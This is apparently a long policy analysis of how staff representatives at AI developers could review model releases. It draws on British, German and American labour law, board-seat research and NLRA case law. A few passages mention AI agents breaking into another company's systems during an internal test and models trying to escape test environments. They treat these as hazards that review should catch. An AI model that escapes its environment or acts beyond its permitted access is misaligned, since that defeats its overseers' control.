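Elected representatives under the 1996 regulations get much less. They may raise hazards with the employer and speak for their group when a government inspector visits, but their listed functions include no right of inspection. *Consulting with representatives*, from the British safety regulator HSE, calls including them in inspections "good practice", which leaves the decision to the employer. DeepMind's London office has no recognised union, so its staff could have only this weaker version today.

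American miners can also summon a government inspector. The Mine Safety and Health Administration's *A Guide for Miners' Representatives* (2026) explains that any two miners can designate a person, group or organisation to represent them. The representative need not work at the mine. The Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, confirmed this in a case about a Utah coal mine, but held that an outsider must first register as a representative under federal rules.

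The *Federal Mine Safety and Health Act of 1977* lets the representative accompany inspectors, watch the monitoring of toxic exposures and see the records. A representative who has reasonable grounds to suspect a violation or an imminent danger can demand an immediate inspection by sending a signed notice. The operator receives a copy with the names removed. The inspector must come as soon as possible, and if there is no violation or danger, the government must tell the representative so in writing. If an inspector declines to act on a reported violation, the representative can ask for a review and get written reasons.

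The miners' representative can call for an inspection, but only the inspector can order people out, for instance when an operator has failed to correct a violation in time. The power to call for an inspection is valuable because the inspector has that authority and knows the site. Inspectors know the sites because the law requires them to examine every underground mine in full at least four times a year. No American agency is known to have similar authority over a frontier AI developer. The nearest substitute would be the independent evaluators the companies promised in September, if staff representatives could call them in and the evaluators could see whatever they asked for.

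### Withholding consent

The German works council can block some decisions. If a decision requires the council's consent and the two sides cannot agree, a conciliation committee decides, according to Business Location Center's *German Works Council Constitution Act*, a plain summary for investors. The employer and the council each name the same number of members to the committee, which also has a neutral chair. The council can therefore block a decision only until the committee rules, and the chair may side with management.

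The *Works Constitution Act* lists 14 such matters, including working hours, methods of pay, accident prevention and devices that monitor employees' behaviour or performance, but not product releases. A works council at a developer's German office could therefore hold up software that scans researchers' messages for leaks, but not the release of a model that breaks into other companies' networks. The Act also requires management to consult the council about plans to use AI in working procedures, and when the council has to assess such a system, the Act deems it necessary to call on an expert. The rule on experts would suit any staff representative who has to argue with a company's best engineers.

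A recent proposal for stronger rights has the same limit. The Institute for Ethics in AI's *Towards a right to shape AI* (2026), a booklet of proposals linked to an expert committee set up by the Spanish government, proposes letting workers collectively shape, validate or veto AI systems introduced into their workplace. These rights would go further than German law, but they would protect people who work with AI from their employer's choices. The booklet does not address whether people who build AI may block its release.

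The procedure in German hiring rules is a more useful guide for this role than their subject matter. A company with more than 20 employees eligible to vote needs the works council's consent to hire someone. The council has one week to refuse in writing, on one of the grounds in the Works Constitution Act, and silence counts as consent. If the council refuses, the employer can ask a labour court to overrule it. In urgent cases the employer may hire provisionally, but if the council disputes the urgency, the employer must apply to the court within three days. An AI developer would have little basis for objecting that a similar timetable would paralyse it.

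Penalties need more thought, because a fine can be too small to matter to a frontier developer. An employer who defies a court order to undo a hire, for example, faces at most €250 a day. The rule on dismissals works much better because it makes any dismissal without prior consultation void. A company could do the same for releases by writing into its own rules that no approval is valid until the representative's opinion is on file.

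### Joining the board

Ferreras (2025), in *Ethical and Safe AI Development*, calls corporate governance the missing piece of AI safety. She is a sociologist who thinks employees invest their labour in a firm much as shareholders invest money, and that they should have a critical voice in its decisions. Board seats are the usual way to give them one.

In German companies with 500 to 2,000 employees, staff choose a third of the supervisory board. Above 2,000 they choose half, but the shareholders' side can in practice pick the chair, who has a second vote to break ties. German company law requires a list of transactions that need the supervisory board's consent, although the board does not run the company day to day. That list could include releasing a model above a certain level of danger. If the board refused, management could appeal to the shareholders, who would need a three-quarters majority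 to override it. Staff directors would need at least one vote from the shareholders' side to refuse consent.

Sweden puts staff on the ordinary board of directors. Unions with a collective agreement can appoint two directors in companies with at least 25 employees, and three in larger companies active in several industries. These directors can never form a majority, and they must stay out of discussions about collective bargaining or industrial action.

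The rules are looser in Britain. The UK Corporate Governance Code, which applies to many companies listed in London, suggests three ways for boards to engage with the workforce. The board can appoint a director from the workforce, set up a formal advisory panel of employees or give an existing non-executive director the job of listening to staff. A company may use another method if it explains why that method works. Rees and Briône, who reviewed company practice for the code's regulator in 2021, found that the listening director was the most popular of the three and that hardly any companies had appointed a worker to the board. This is unsurprising, because a listening director costs almost nothing and adds nobody new to the board. For staff who want an independent voice, a listening director is not an adequate substitute for a representative of their own.

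A representative who becomes a director takes on a director's legal duties. OpenAI's and Anthropic's businesses are both incorporated in Delaware, where directors owe duties of care and loyalty to the corporation and its shareholders. Because both are public benefit corporations, their directors must also weigh the interests of people the company's conduct materially affects. A staff director could therefore vote to delay a release on safety grounds and have a good legal answer if investors objected. But the director could not promise in advance to follow a staff vote, and British law expressly requires every director to exercise independent judgment.

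Confidentiality is likely to be the bigger nuisance. Board papers at an AI developer may describe unreleased models, security failures and deals in progress, and a director who passes them to colleagues risks removal and a lawsuit. In Germany, works council members may share confidential information with the staff representatives on the supervisory board, but those directors have their own duty of secrecy and cannot freely share information in return. A staff director can ask colleagues what worries them and tell the board, but may not be allowed to explain why the board ignored their concerns.

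One staff director on a board of seven will be outvoted whenever the other six agree. The director can still demand documents, ask executives awkward questions and insist that the minutes record a dissent, all of which is useful, especially if the board later has to explain itself to a court. But these are mostly powers to get information and ask questions, which a company could give to someone who isn't on the board.

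A board observer has roughly that arrangement. The observer's rights come from a contract, so the company and the staff could write them as they liked. In *Obasi Investment v. Tibet Pharmaceuticals* (2019), a federal appeals court ruled that two observers did not have directors' liability for errors in a company's share-offering documents, partly because they could not vote and their loyalty lay with the firm that had placed them. An observer chosen by staff could likewise owe loyalty to staff, although one who remained an employee would still have an employee's duties. But the company normally reserves the right to send observers out when the board takes legal advice or discusses a conflict of interest. A company could describe almost any safety dispute as a legal matter or a conflict of interest, so the contract would have to define those exceptions tightly.

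### What studies of board seats and safety committees have found

Economists have good evidence about what happens when the law puts workers on boards. *Labor in the Boardroom* (Jäger, Schoefer and Heining, 2021) studies a change in German law. Stock corporations with fewer than 500 employees had to give workers a third of their supervisory board seats if they were incorporated before 10 August 1994, but later ones did not. The paper compares companies incorporated shortly before and after that date, which should otherwise be similar. It also compares them with limited liability companies, which the change did not cover, in case 1994 was an unusual year for founding a business.

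The study found that worker directors had no effect on wages, the pay structure or the share of income that went to workers. Investment did not fall, although a standard argument against worker power predicts that it would. If anything, the companies with worker directors accumulated more capital. These results suggest that giving staff a minority of board seats is unlikely to either wreck a company or transform it.

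Evidence from Finland supports the same conclusion. In 1991 Finland gave workers in companies with at least 150 employees a right to representation on boards or in senior management bodies. *Voice at Work* (Harju, Jäger and Schoefer, 2021) compares companies above and below that size before and after the change. Workers were no less likely to quit, and measures of job quality, such as security and health, improved slightly at most. Productivity and company survival also rose a little. Based on interviews and surveys, the paper concludes that representation mainly helped workers and managers share information and did little to increase workers' power.

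The two studies suggest that worker directors' few votes matter less than what the directors learn and pass on. If so, an AI developer's staff might gain more from good access to documents than from a board seat without that access. Neither study measured whether worker directors make a company's products safer.

Research on workplace injuries is closer to the subject, although its methods are weaker. *Unions, Safety Committees and Workplace Injuries* (Reilly, Paci and Holl, 1995) used a 1990 survey of British manufacturing plants. Plants with joint safety committees where unions appointed all the worker members had 5.7 fewer injuries per 1,000 employees than plants where management alone decided on safety. The analysis controlled for differences between the plants, but a company that takes safety seriously may be more willing to accept such a committee.

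Morantz, in *Coal Mine Safety* (2013), studied American underground coal mines between 1993 and 2010. Unionised mines had 14% to 32% fewer traumatic injuries and 29% to 83% fewer deaths, but they reported more injuries in total, most likely because union miners were more willing to report minor ones. The number of reported incidents would probably be a similarly misleading measure of a staff representative's performance at an AI developer, because a good representative may well make the company look worse at first.

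A committee that exists mostly on paper does much less. Pennsylvania gives companies a 5% discount on workers' compensation insurance if they have a certified joint safety committee. Liu and colleagues (2010) evaluated the programme and found no overall link between taking part and lower injury rates. Among the participants they checked, those that followed the programme's requirements had better results. This group was small, and the compliant companies may have differed in other ways, but the pattern is plausible.

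### What carries over to catastrophic AI risks

The injury studies come from workplaces where accidents are common enough to count. A severe AI catastrophe might have a 1% chance of happening at a company in a given year, which would give the company about a 90% chance of going ten years without one. If an excellent representative halved the annual risk, that chance would rise to about 95%. After ten years without a catastrophe, nobody could tell the two companies apart by their records, and executives at both would probably believe that their system worked.

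The representative would have to look at near misses instead. The British right to investigate a "dangerous occurrence" is a good model because it applies even when no one has been hurt. At an AI developer, an agent escaping its test environment or someone bypassing a safeguard should trigger the same right. The powers also need to cover training and internal use. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, and a representative who could look only at finished products would have been too late to investigate.

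Another difference is that miners who report a cracked roof are protecting their own lives. AI staff share the risk of a global catastrophe with everyone else, but most of the people a dangerous model might harm do not work at the company and cannot vote for its staff representative. Staff can see the hazard best, but they do not have the same personal stake in stopping it as miners do. This is a good reason to involve outside evaluators and not rely on the staff representative as the only check.

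Finally, miners can leave a dangerous tunnel and return after repairs. A company can sometimes withdraw a model it runs on its own computers, but it cannot recall one whose weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) it has published or lost to a thief. A right to complain afterwards is almost no use when a step cannot be reversed.

### A staff representative reviews a model release

Suppose a developer plans to release a model that is very good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. The developer's staff have elected a representative, who works with a technical adviser of her choice. No statute gives her a right to review the release, so an agreement with the company or the company's own rules would have to create one. The procedure below combines parts of the British and German systems, and the numbers of days are estimates of how long a serious review takes.

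She would need these documents:

- the company's full risk assessment, and a draft of the public report on the model's tests and dangers;
- detailed test results, including failed tests and any that the company shortened or dropped;
- reports by outside evaluators, with a note of what they could not see;
- the log of safety incidents during training and internal use;
- the results of attempts to break the model's safeguards;
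- written objections from staff, and the advice of any internal safety committee;
- the release plan, including how the company would withdraw the model.

Whoever holds the role would not need the model's weights, its training recipe or customers' names. Withholding this information removes much of the company's best argument for secrecy.

| Working day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The company hands over the documents and stops changing the version it intends to release |
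| 1–2 | The representative lists anything missing, and the clock stops until it arrives |
| 3–7 | She interviews testers in private and can ask the company to repeat a test |
| 8 | She meets the executive who will decide on the release |
| 10 | She gives her written opinion; silence counts as no objection |
| 12 | If she has objected, the executive must reply in writing by now |
| 17 | If they still disagree, the board's safety committee must hear her and decide by now |

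Suppose the testers tell her that they checked whether the model would try to escape its test environment, but used a version from three weeks earlier. The company has since trained the model further on hacking tasks. She objects on day 10 and asks for a retest. The executive replies that the later training was minor and that repeating every test would take two weeks. She answers that she wants only the escape tests repeated, which the testers think would take four days.

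Her objection suspends the release until the safety committee decides. The committee can order the tests, impose some other condition or overrule her. If it overrules her, it must give written reasons, and the release goes ahead. Her objection then goes to the full board and the outside evaluators, and the company publishes a summary of it with a reply. In an emergency, such as a security flaw in a model already in use, the company could release a fix first and take the dispute to the committee within three days. That exception should never cover publishing a model's weights.

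A temporary block by the elected representative is probably better than the final veto some safety campaigners would want, because one person can be wrong, and a permanent veto would give the company and its investors a huge incentive to influence the election. But the value of a temporary block depends on the committee. If executives sit on it, or if it has never refused them anything, her objection achieves little beyond a week's delay.

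Management might also try to deflect criticism by announcing that the staff representative had approved the model. Her opinion should therefore list the documents she saw and the questions she had no time to examine, and the company should have to publish that list whenever it cites her.

The agreement also has to name the outsiders with whom the representative may discuss confidential material. If she had to guess whether she would be fired for calling an independent evaluator, she probably wouldn't call. OpenAI accused the three researchers it dismissed in October of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation, according to Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'*.

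## Choosing a legal form that American law allows

An American company could be breaking the law if it created a post for a staff representative who can object to a model's release in writing and get a written answer from an executive. German works councils routinely do roughly the same thing, but section 8(a)(2) of the National Labor Relations Act (NLRA) bans American employers from dominating staff bodies. Neither the company's good intentions nor the staff's approval of the arrangement is a defence.

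### The company-run plans of 1915 to 1935

In April 1914, during a coal strike in Colorado, militiamen and company guards attacked a strikers' camp at Ludlow. About 20 people died, many of them children. The Rockefeller family controlled the largest employer in the dispute, the Colorado Fuel and Iron Company. John D. Rockefeller Jr. would not recognise the miners' union, but he hired William Lyon Mackenzie King, a labour expert and later prime minister of Canada, to design an alternative. Under the plan the company introduced in October 1915, miners elected representatives who sat with managers on joint committees for safety, housing and other matters. The company paid the costs and still did not recognise the union.

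Other employers copied the idea, and it spread much faster after 1933, when a new federal law promised employees the right to bargain through representatives of their own choosing. Many companies responded by setting up their own representation plans. By 1934 such plans covered more than a million employees, according to Dennis Devaney's concurring opinion in the National Labor Relations Board's *Electromation, Inc* (1992). Employers' organisations circulated model texts, so many plans had almost identical paragraphs.

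Some of these bodies looked fairly democratic. At Bethlehem Steel's plant in Sparrows Point, Maryland, 6,599 workers elected 78 representatives in March 1933, and the company paid them for their time. One representative told senators that the money "certainly does not bias us in any sense of the word". But the manager who set up the Greyhound bus company's plan wrote privately that the company should pick committee members who "will work for the interest of the company and will not be radical".

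Senator Robert Wagner, who sponsored the NLRA, considered these company unions the greatest obstacle to real bargaining. Witnesses told Congress that company unions appeared to represent workers but weren't loyal to them, and that they used up energy workers might have put into founding a real union. The economist Edwin Witte warned that the draft bill might miss the most common kind, which had no members or dues and was only a method of electing representatives, and Congress widened the bill's definition to include it. Letting staff vote therefore does not make a company-run council lawful, and a company probably could not escape the rule by having staff elect one person instead of a committee.

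### The four parts of the test

The ban protects only a "labor organization", so the Board must first decide whether a council is one. Section 2(5) covers "any organization of any kind", including an "employee representation committee or plan", if employees take part in it and it exists "in whole or in part" for "dealing with employers" over grievances, pay, hours or "conditions of work". Section 8(a)(2) then forbids an employer "to dominate or interfere with the formation or administration" of such a body, or to "contribute financial or other support to it". Put in order, the test is:

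1. Do employees take part?
2. Does the body deal with management, meaning that there is a pattern of proposals and responses?
3. Do those dealings touch working conditions?
4. Did the employer create, control or fund the body?

A council that meets all four conditions is normally unlawful, although the law allows modest help to an independent body. For a committee or plan, the Board also looks for evidence that its members represent other employees.

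Almost any staff council meets the condition that employees take part, because the condition does not require officers, bylaws, dues or regular meetings. A committee made up entirely of executives would not meet it, because the NLRA does not count executives as employees.

**Dealing with management.** The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *National Labor Relations Board v. Cabot Carbon Co* (1959). In 1943, at the suggestion of a wartime government agency, Cabot Carbon and an affiliate, which made carbon black and oilfield equipment, set up employee committees at their plants. Employees elected two or three colleagues to each committee for a year. The committees met managers monthly, handled grievances and made requests about holidays, sick leave and wages, but never sought a formal contract. A lower court held that the committees were not "dealing with" the companies because they did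 not bargain in the usual sense.

The Supreme Court disagreed, noting that in 1935 the Secretary of Labor had proposed replacing "dealing" with "bargaining collectively" and Congress had not adopted the change. The companies also argued that the committees only made recommendations and that management made the final decisions. The Court replied that management also decides whether to grant a union's requests, but an independent union is free to insist on them. It upheld the Board's order against the companies. An AI developer therefore could not make a company-run council lawful by calling it "advisory".

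*E. I. du Pont de Nemours* (1993) applied the rule to six safety committees and a fitness committee at Du Pont's chemical works in Deepwater, New Jersey. The works already had a union, according to FindLaw's *Employee Participation Programs Put Employers At Risk*. Managers sat on the committees as full members and decisions required consensus, so a manager could block any proposal. The Board held that the committees were dealing with Du Pont, that Du Pont dominated them, and that it had bypassed the union on matters such as prizes for safe work. The Board ordered the company to disband the committees.

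The Board did allow Du Pont's safety conferences, where employees shared experiences and ideas without making proposals as a group. It explained that an isolated incident is not dealing, which ordinarily means "a pattern or practice" in which employees make proposals over time and management accepts or rejects them.

One of the disputes in the D.C. Circuit's *T-Mobile USA, Inc. v. National Labor Relations Board* (2024) was how much is enough. The ruling was the last in a long case about T-Voice, a program T-Mobile launched in 2015 for the staff who answered customers' calls. The company chose and paid "representatives", who collected "pain points" from colleagues, entered them in a database and passed management's replies back. One representative asked for 45 dual monitors for a department. T-Mobile bought them and credited the T-Voice team in its newsletter.

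The Communications Workers of America, a union that had been trying to organise these employees since 2009, filed a charge in February 2016. An administrative law judge ruled against T-Mobile in 2017. The Board, then under Republican control, reversed that ruling in 2019 and likened the scheme to a suggestion box, according to Bloomberg Law's *T-Mobile's 'T-Voice' Program Violates Labor Law, Court Agrees*. It reasoned that the representatives had submitted proposals one by one and the group had never adopted them. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, sent the case back in 2021 because earlier decisions supported the opposite result. In November 2022 the Board reversed its position and ordered T-Mobile to disband T-Voice.

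The court upheld that order two to one in January 2024. It agreed that a proposal counts as the group's if a member makes it while representing colleagues. T-Mobile objected that the Board had relied on only six examples, a tiny share of what staff had submitted. The majority thought six were enough on these facts, partly because T-Mobile had told employees "T-Voice is your voice", but did not rule out that six might be too few in another case.

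T-Mobile lost, but the ruling came almost eight years after the charge, and the Board changed sides in that time. The court also asked only whether the Board's reading of the law was reasonable, not whether it was the best one. In June 2024 the Supreme Court told federal judges to stop deferring to agencies in that way, so another court could reconsider the question, and a company's lawyers should not treat the present rules as permanent.

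**Working conditions.** Electromation, an Indiana maker of electrical parts with about 200 employees, cut its attendance bonus and replaced the 1989 pay rise with lump sums. After 68 employees signed a petition against the new attendance policy, management announced five "action committees" on subjects such as absenteeism, bonuses and pay progression. Each would have six employees and one or two managers. This part of the case was easy to decide because bonuses and absence rules are obviously working conditions.

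The *T-Mobile* ruling extends this idea. The company argued that several proposals concerned customers' problems, but the court replied that solving those problems was the employees' job. It accepted that training, equipment and performance measures were all conditions of work. It is unsettled whether a model's safety is a working condition for the people who build it. But a council that asked for better testing tools, or for changes to how the company appraises safety researchers, could meet this part of the definition either way. Adding many purely technical subjects to its agenda would not take the council outside the definition, which includes bodies that deal with the employer only "in part".

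**Creation, control or funding.** At Electromation, management came up with the committees, wrote their goals, set their size and limited each employee to one. Employees had to either take part or keep rules they disliked. The bonus committee's first proposal went no further because the company's controller, who sat on the committee, said it cost too much. The National Labor Relations Board pointed out that this put the company on both sides of the bargaining table. It ordered Electromation to disband the committees and post a notice, and the federal appeals court for the Seventh Circuit upheld the order in 1994.

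The Board does not need to prove that an employer is hostile to unions. It ruled against Electromation even though the company did not know, when it set up the committees, that the Teamsters union was organising its staff. In a 1939 case about the Newport News shipyard, the Supreme Court let the Board disband a committee that employees apparently liked and wanted to keep. The theory is that a company-run body is most harmful when it succeeds, because staff then mistake it for a body they chose themselves.

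### Forms that the law allows

The simplest lawful arrangement is a suggestion scheme. Employees submit ideas through a box or an online form, and the company can use or ignore them. Brainstorming meetings are also lawful if they produce a range of ideas and the group does not make proposals. A lawyer quoted in EHS Today's *Do's, Don'ts of Employee Safety Committees* advises companies to use volunteers or random selection, rotate the members, and have the group present several ideas instead of one. This is sensible legal advice, but it is designed to keep the group from agreeing on a position and pressing it on management.

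**Information sharing** is similarly safe. Management can brief staff on a model's test results and answer questions, as long as the meetings don't become regular negotiations with employees who speak for others. Nobody claimed that Electromation's meetings with eight employees before it formed its committees were unlawful. A company could share far more with its staff than most do without risking a violation of section 8(a)(2).

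**Committees with delegated power** are more interesting for AI safety. The main precedent is the National Labor Relations Board's decision in *Crown Cork & Seal Co* (2001), which concerned a can factory in Texas with about 150 employees. Every employee belonged to one of four production teams. A team could stop the production line without a manager's approval, halt a delivery of scratched cans, and design and install a guard on a dangerous machine. It could also discipline its members, but not suspend or dismiss them.

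Three other committees handled plant policies, promotions and safety across the teams. Formally, they could only make recommendations, but the plant manager could not recall overruling one. He said that if the safety committee wanted more anti-slip grit on a floor that looked fine to him, he would install it "because they work there, I don't".

The Board held that none of the seven committees was a labor organization. It reasoned that the committees were exercising management's authority, so their recommendations were like those any junior manager makes to a superior. The Board followed *General Foods* (1977), in which teams of factory workers had scheduled overtime and assigned jobs among themselves.

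The distinction can be very fine. In *Keeler Brass* (1995), a company-run grievance committee recommended rehiring a dismissed employee. Management refused but changed the attendance policy, and the committee then heard more evidence and reversed itself. The Board treated this exchange as dealing. At Crown Cork, too, management once sent back a layoff policy because it gave weight to seniority, and the final version left seniority out. The Board seems to have decided that case differently because such interventions were rare and the committees had real authority of their own.

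Sachs, a Harvard labour law professor, argues in *A New Way Forward for VW Tennessee* that *Crown Cork* may even permit a works council without a union. He had previously thought that such a council, which Volkswagen wanted at its Tennessee plant, was probably illegal. He now thinks that a council with managerial functions could make recommendations on all terms of employment, and even argue with executives over them, because it would be part of management and management cannot "deal with" itself. He claims only that the argument is plausible. It stretches the case a good deal, since a council that executives often overruled would look much more like the committees in *Electromation* than those in *Crown Cork*.

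**Bodies that employees set up themselves** may deal with management over anything. Wagner said that an employer should perhaps not be penalised for merely suggesting that employees form a committee, but that it must not help to draft the bylaws. If employees decide the structure, the company's ability to influence the body does not by itself count as domination. The company may also pay members for time spent conferring with it during working hours, and lending a meeting room is not automatically unlawful. In 1974 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, refused to enforce a Board order against Hertzka & Knowles, an architects' firm whose employees had proposed the committees themselves.

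A staff-founded group should limit the support it accepts from the company. If the company pays for the group's office and adviser, the payments may be unlawful support, and the company could withdraw them during a dispute. The company must also be careful about whom it says the group represents. In 1961 the Supreme Court held that an employer broke the law by recognising a union for a whole group of employees when only a minority supported it, even though the employer honestly believed a majority did. Executives at an AI developer could meet the leaders of a 40-person safety group and answer its letters, but they could not make it the exclusive representative of 3,000 employees.

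A **recognised union** avoids that problem because a majority has chosen it, so the company can negotiate with it openly. They can also agree to set up a joint safety committee, with the union selecting its staff members. This is the most legally secure way to get an elected council that negotiates, but it requires a successful organising campaign.

Lawmakers could also expand the state and local rules that already require some companies to have health and safety committees, as Liebman (2018), a former chair of the Board, suggests. She describes these committees as works councils for a single subject. She prefers this approach to works councils required by government, which she thinks would revive the old dispute over section 8(a)(2). A state could try to have the committees cover serious AI incidents too, though a developer might argue that federal labour law overrides such a rule.

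### Does the ban block useful cooperation?

Employers have tried to relax the ban at least twice. In 1947 the House of Representatives voted to let companies without unions form employee committees and discuss wages and grievances with them, but the final law left that out. After *Electromation*, Republicans in Congress tried again with the Teamwork for Employees and Managers Act, or TEAM Act. It would have let employers set up bodies to discuss matters of mutual interest, including safety, as long as the bodies did not claim to be unions or negotiate collective agreements. Congress passed it in 1996 and President Clinton vetoed it, saying it would undermine employees' right to choose independent representatives.

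At a U.S. Senate hearing, the bill's sponsor, Nancy Kassebaum, said that *Electromation* had cast doubt on the legality of every employee involvement programme. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, had argued in 1993 that the ban threatened cooperation that companies needed to compete. The employers' case has some force. The law prohibits some bodies that do no obvious harm and that employees like, and it is hard to predict where the Board will draw the line, so a cautious lawyer will often tell a company to do nothing.

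The AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, told a federal commission that the supposed obstacle was a "red herring", because the ban did not inhibit any form of participation worth encouraging. The Electromation case helps explain the unions' suspicion. When the Teamsters demanded recognition, the company withdrew from the committees but implied that it would return to them after the election. The union lost the election, Multinational Monitor (1993) reported, and complained that the committees had denied workers a fair choice. It is impossible to know whether the committees changed the result, but an employer that can offer or suspend an alternative to a union has an advantage.

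Kassebaum exaggerated the threat. The Board had said its decision did not condemn employee committees in general, and *Crown Cork* later showed how much a company could lawfully delegate. But the AFL-CIO's position is also too simple. A developer that sincerely wanted to copy the German works council, with staff elections, paid time and regular consultation on working conditions, could not safely do so on its own initiative. Staff can get most of the same features by founding the council themselves, but that takes more work and depends on enough of them being willing to support it by name.

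### Three charters for an AI safety council

Suppose a developer in San Francisco decides to set up an "AI safety council" and its lawyers draft three charters. The company would create and fund the council under all three, so whether the law allows it depends on what the council does.

| | Appointed advisers | Elected council that negotiates | Elected panel that decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do employees take part? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
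| Does it deal with management? | Possibly | Yes | No, if its decisions stand |
| Does it touch working conditions? | Not if it stays technical | Yes | Probably, in part |
| Does the company create, control or fund it? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Likely result | Lawful, with some risk | Unlawful | Probably lawful |

**Appointed advisers.** Suppose the chief executive picks five senior researchers to assess dangerous capabilities before each release. This is much like any other technical assignment, because they give their own professional opinions and do not speak for colleagues. The risk is that they start to do so. Colleagues might ask them to complain about weekend testing shifts, management might change the shifts, and a company newsletter might thank the council for speaking up. If that happens regularly, the company has recreated T-Voice. The charter should require advisers to refer such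 complaints elsewhere. The council is lawful largely because it does not represent anyone, and even with that rule the chief executive can replace any adviser who becomes inconvenient.

**An elected council that negotiates.** Staff elect nine members under rules the company wrote. The council meets executives monthly to negotiate over safety staffing, protection for people who report problems, and discipline for leaks. This charter meets all four conditions, even though staff elect the members. A single employee could bring the case, as one did at Crown Cork. The Board would probably order the company to disband the council and post a notice. That would cost the company very little money, but staff might lose their representatives in the middle of a dispute.

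The same council could be lawful if employees wrote its rules, ran its elections and controlled its money. The company could meet with it and let members attend on paid time. To bargain for everyone, the council would need majority support, and it would then legally be a union regardless of its name.

One option is an elected panel that makes decisions itself by majority vote. Staff elect seven members and management appoints two. The panel can suspend a model's release for up to 17 working days and order the company to repeat a test, and no executive can reverse either decision. This resembles the power of a Crown Cork team to stop the production line. In *du Pont* the Board also said that a committee is not dealing with management if it can decide matters for itself by majority vote and managers are in the minority.

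Letting the panel order a new test is legally safer and more useful than letting it only request one and wait for an executive's reply. Repeated requests could amount to "dealing" with the company where they involved working conditions. The company should also keep pay, discipline and working hours off the panel's agenda unless it is prepared to let the panel decide those too.

Members might lose the NLRA's protection under this charter. In 1980 the Supreme Court held that professors at Yeshiva University were managers because they effectively ran its academic affairs, and so had no right to bargain under the Act. In *Crown Cork* the Board left open whether committee members were supervisors. Researchers who decide whether a model can be released might therefore have no protection under the Act when executives are angriest with them.

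The company could also take the power back. The Board observed in *General Foods* that an employer can withdraw delegated authority as unilaterally as it granted it. A developer that wanted staff to trust the panel could require an outside body's consent before anyone abolished the panel or cut its powers. At Anthropic, that body could be the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

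## Which staff and which safety demands the law protects

Suppose an AI developer fires staff for signing a letter that asks for a bigger safety team. The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB) can order the company to reinstate a signatory only if the National Labor Relations Act (NLRA) counts that person as an employee and the letter concerned the signatories' interests as employees. Many people at a frontier developer would meet the first condition but fail the second, because they are worried about the public rather than their own jobs.

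### Who counts as an employee

The Act excludes **supervisors**, so a company can generally fire them for joining a union. The Act lists 12 powers that make someone a supervisor, including the power to hire, discipline or assign other employees, or "responsibly to direct" them. One power is enough if the person uses it for the employer and with independent judgment. A job title such as "lead" does not determine whether someone is a supervisor, and whoever claims that a person is one has to prove it.

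The leading decision is the NLRB's *Oakwood Healthcare, Inc* (2006), about the charge nurses who ran shifts at a hospital in Taylor, Michigan. According to the law firm Littler, the Board defined assigning as giving someone a place, a time or significant overall duties, which does not include telling a colleague to do one particular task. Another law firm, Benesch, explains that directing others "responsibly" requires having authority over the work and being accountable if it goes badly. The Board found that none of the nurses met the standard for responsible direction, but the permanent charge nurses were still supervisors because they used their own judgment in matching nurses to patients.

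A research lead who decides which of six colleagues will work on which project next quarter is therefore probably a supervisor. A lead who only sets the technical direction, reviews code and asks a colleague to rerun an experiment is probably still an employee. The first lead cannot avoid supervisor status by arguing that her staffing choices are scientific, because the Supreme Court held in 2001 that the test is how much discretion a person has, not whether it is professional or technical, as Littler notes. The Board has also treated people as supervisors when they spent only 10% to 15% of their time on supervisory work.

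The Act's text does not exclude **managers**. The Board's lawyer told the U.S. Supreme Court in the *Bell Aerospace* case that the exclusion was "a Board concept". The case concerned 25 buyers of supplies for an aerospace plant in Wheatfield, New York. The Board believed that Congress had meant to exclude only managers who dealt with labor relations policies. In 1974 the Court disagreed and held that the Act excludes everyone who formulates management's policies and puts them into effect, according to LexPlug's case summary, *National Labor Relations Board v. Bell Aerospace Company Division of Textron Inc*. It left the Board to decide whether the buyers fit that description.

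A **safety researcher who writes release policy** has more reason to worry about the *Yeshiva* ruling of 1980, in which the U.S. Supreme Court treated professors as managers. The professors followed their professional judgment rather than the administration's wishes, but the Court reasoned that the university depended on that judgment to make and apply its policies. The ruling did not extend to professionals whose decisions are a routine part of their job, which should cover most engineers. The researcher is probably an employee if executives seriously review the danger thresholds she drafts, but she looks more like the professors, and has less protection, if her drafts nearly always become policy unchanged.

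Researchers and engineers do not lose protection because they have access to secrets such as unreleased model weights. The National Labor Relations Board excludes "confidential employees", but it limits the term to people who assist managers responsible for labor relations. The U.S. Supreme Court accepted this practice in a 1981 case about a dismissed secretary.

The word **contractor** covers two groups. Independent contractors run their own businesses and have no rights under the Act. Many people whom technology companies call contractors are employees of a staffing agency, and the Act protects them in that job. For example, the guards who voted in September to authorise a strike at AI offices work for staffing agencies. A developer's own employees may also speak up for contractors. In *American Federation for Children* (2023), the Board ruled that employees can be protected when they campaign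 for people who are not employees under the Act, according to SHRM, an association of human resources managers. The decision reversed one from 2019, and a later Board could reverse this one.

An engineer who directs AI agents but no people is almost certainly not a supervisor, because the Act refers to authority over "other employees" and software is not an employee. The Board is not known to have ruled on this. A research lead whose team shrank until she managed only agents would probably gain protection, though she could still be excluded as a manager if she made company policy.

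### Working conditions and the public's safety

The Act protects employees who act together for "mutual aid or protection". The main authority on that phrase is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Eastex, Inc. v. National Labor Relations Board* (1978). Employees at a paper products plant in Silsbee, Texas, wanted to hand out a union newsletter in areas where nobody was working. In it, the union asked employees to oppose adding the state's "right-to-work" law, which barred compulsory union membership, to the Texas constitution. It also criticised the President for vetoing an increase in the minimum wage from $1.60 to $2.00 an hour. The company banned the newsletter because it thought these parts had nothing to do with its relationship with the union.

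The Court ruled for the employees. They were free to seek better pay and conditions through legislators as well as through their employer, and they could support the employees of other companies. All of them earned more than the minimum wage, but a higher minimum tends to raise other wages too. The Court also said that at some point the link between an activity and employees' interests "becomes so attenuated" that the Act no longer protects the activity, and it left the Board to decide where that point lies case by case.

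Gaskins (2026) collects the results in *Sustainability Meets Solidarity*, a Columbia Law School journal article about employees who campaign on climate change. The comparison is useful because climate change also threatens everyone, not just employees of the companies that contribute to it. Gaskins wants the law to protect these campaigns, so his predictions may be a little optimistic, but the cases he reports show a fairly consistent pattern.

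The Board protects employees who act on concerns about their health, pay or job security, even by lobbying. In *Kaiser Engineers* (1974), it protected engineers who wrote to members of Congress because they feared they would lose their jobs under looser immigration rules. In *GHR Energy* (1989), it protected an employee who testified to the Senate and a state agency that his employer was discharging hazardous waste into a waterway. The Board did so because the waste also endangered employees who handled it.

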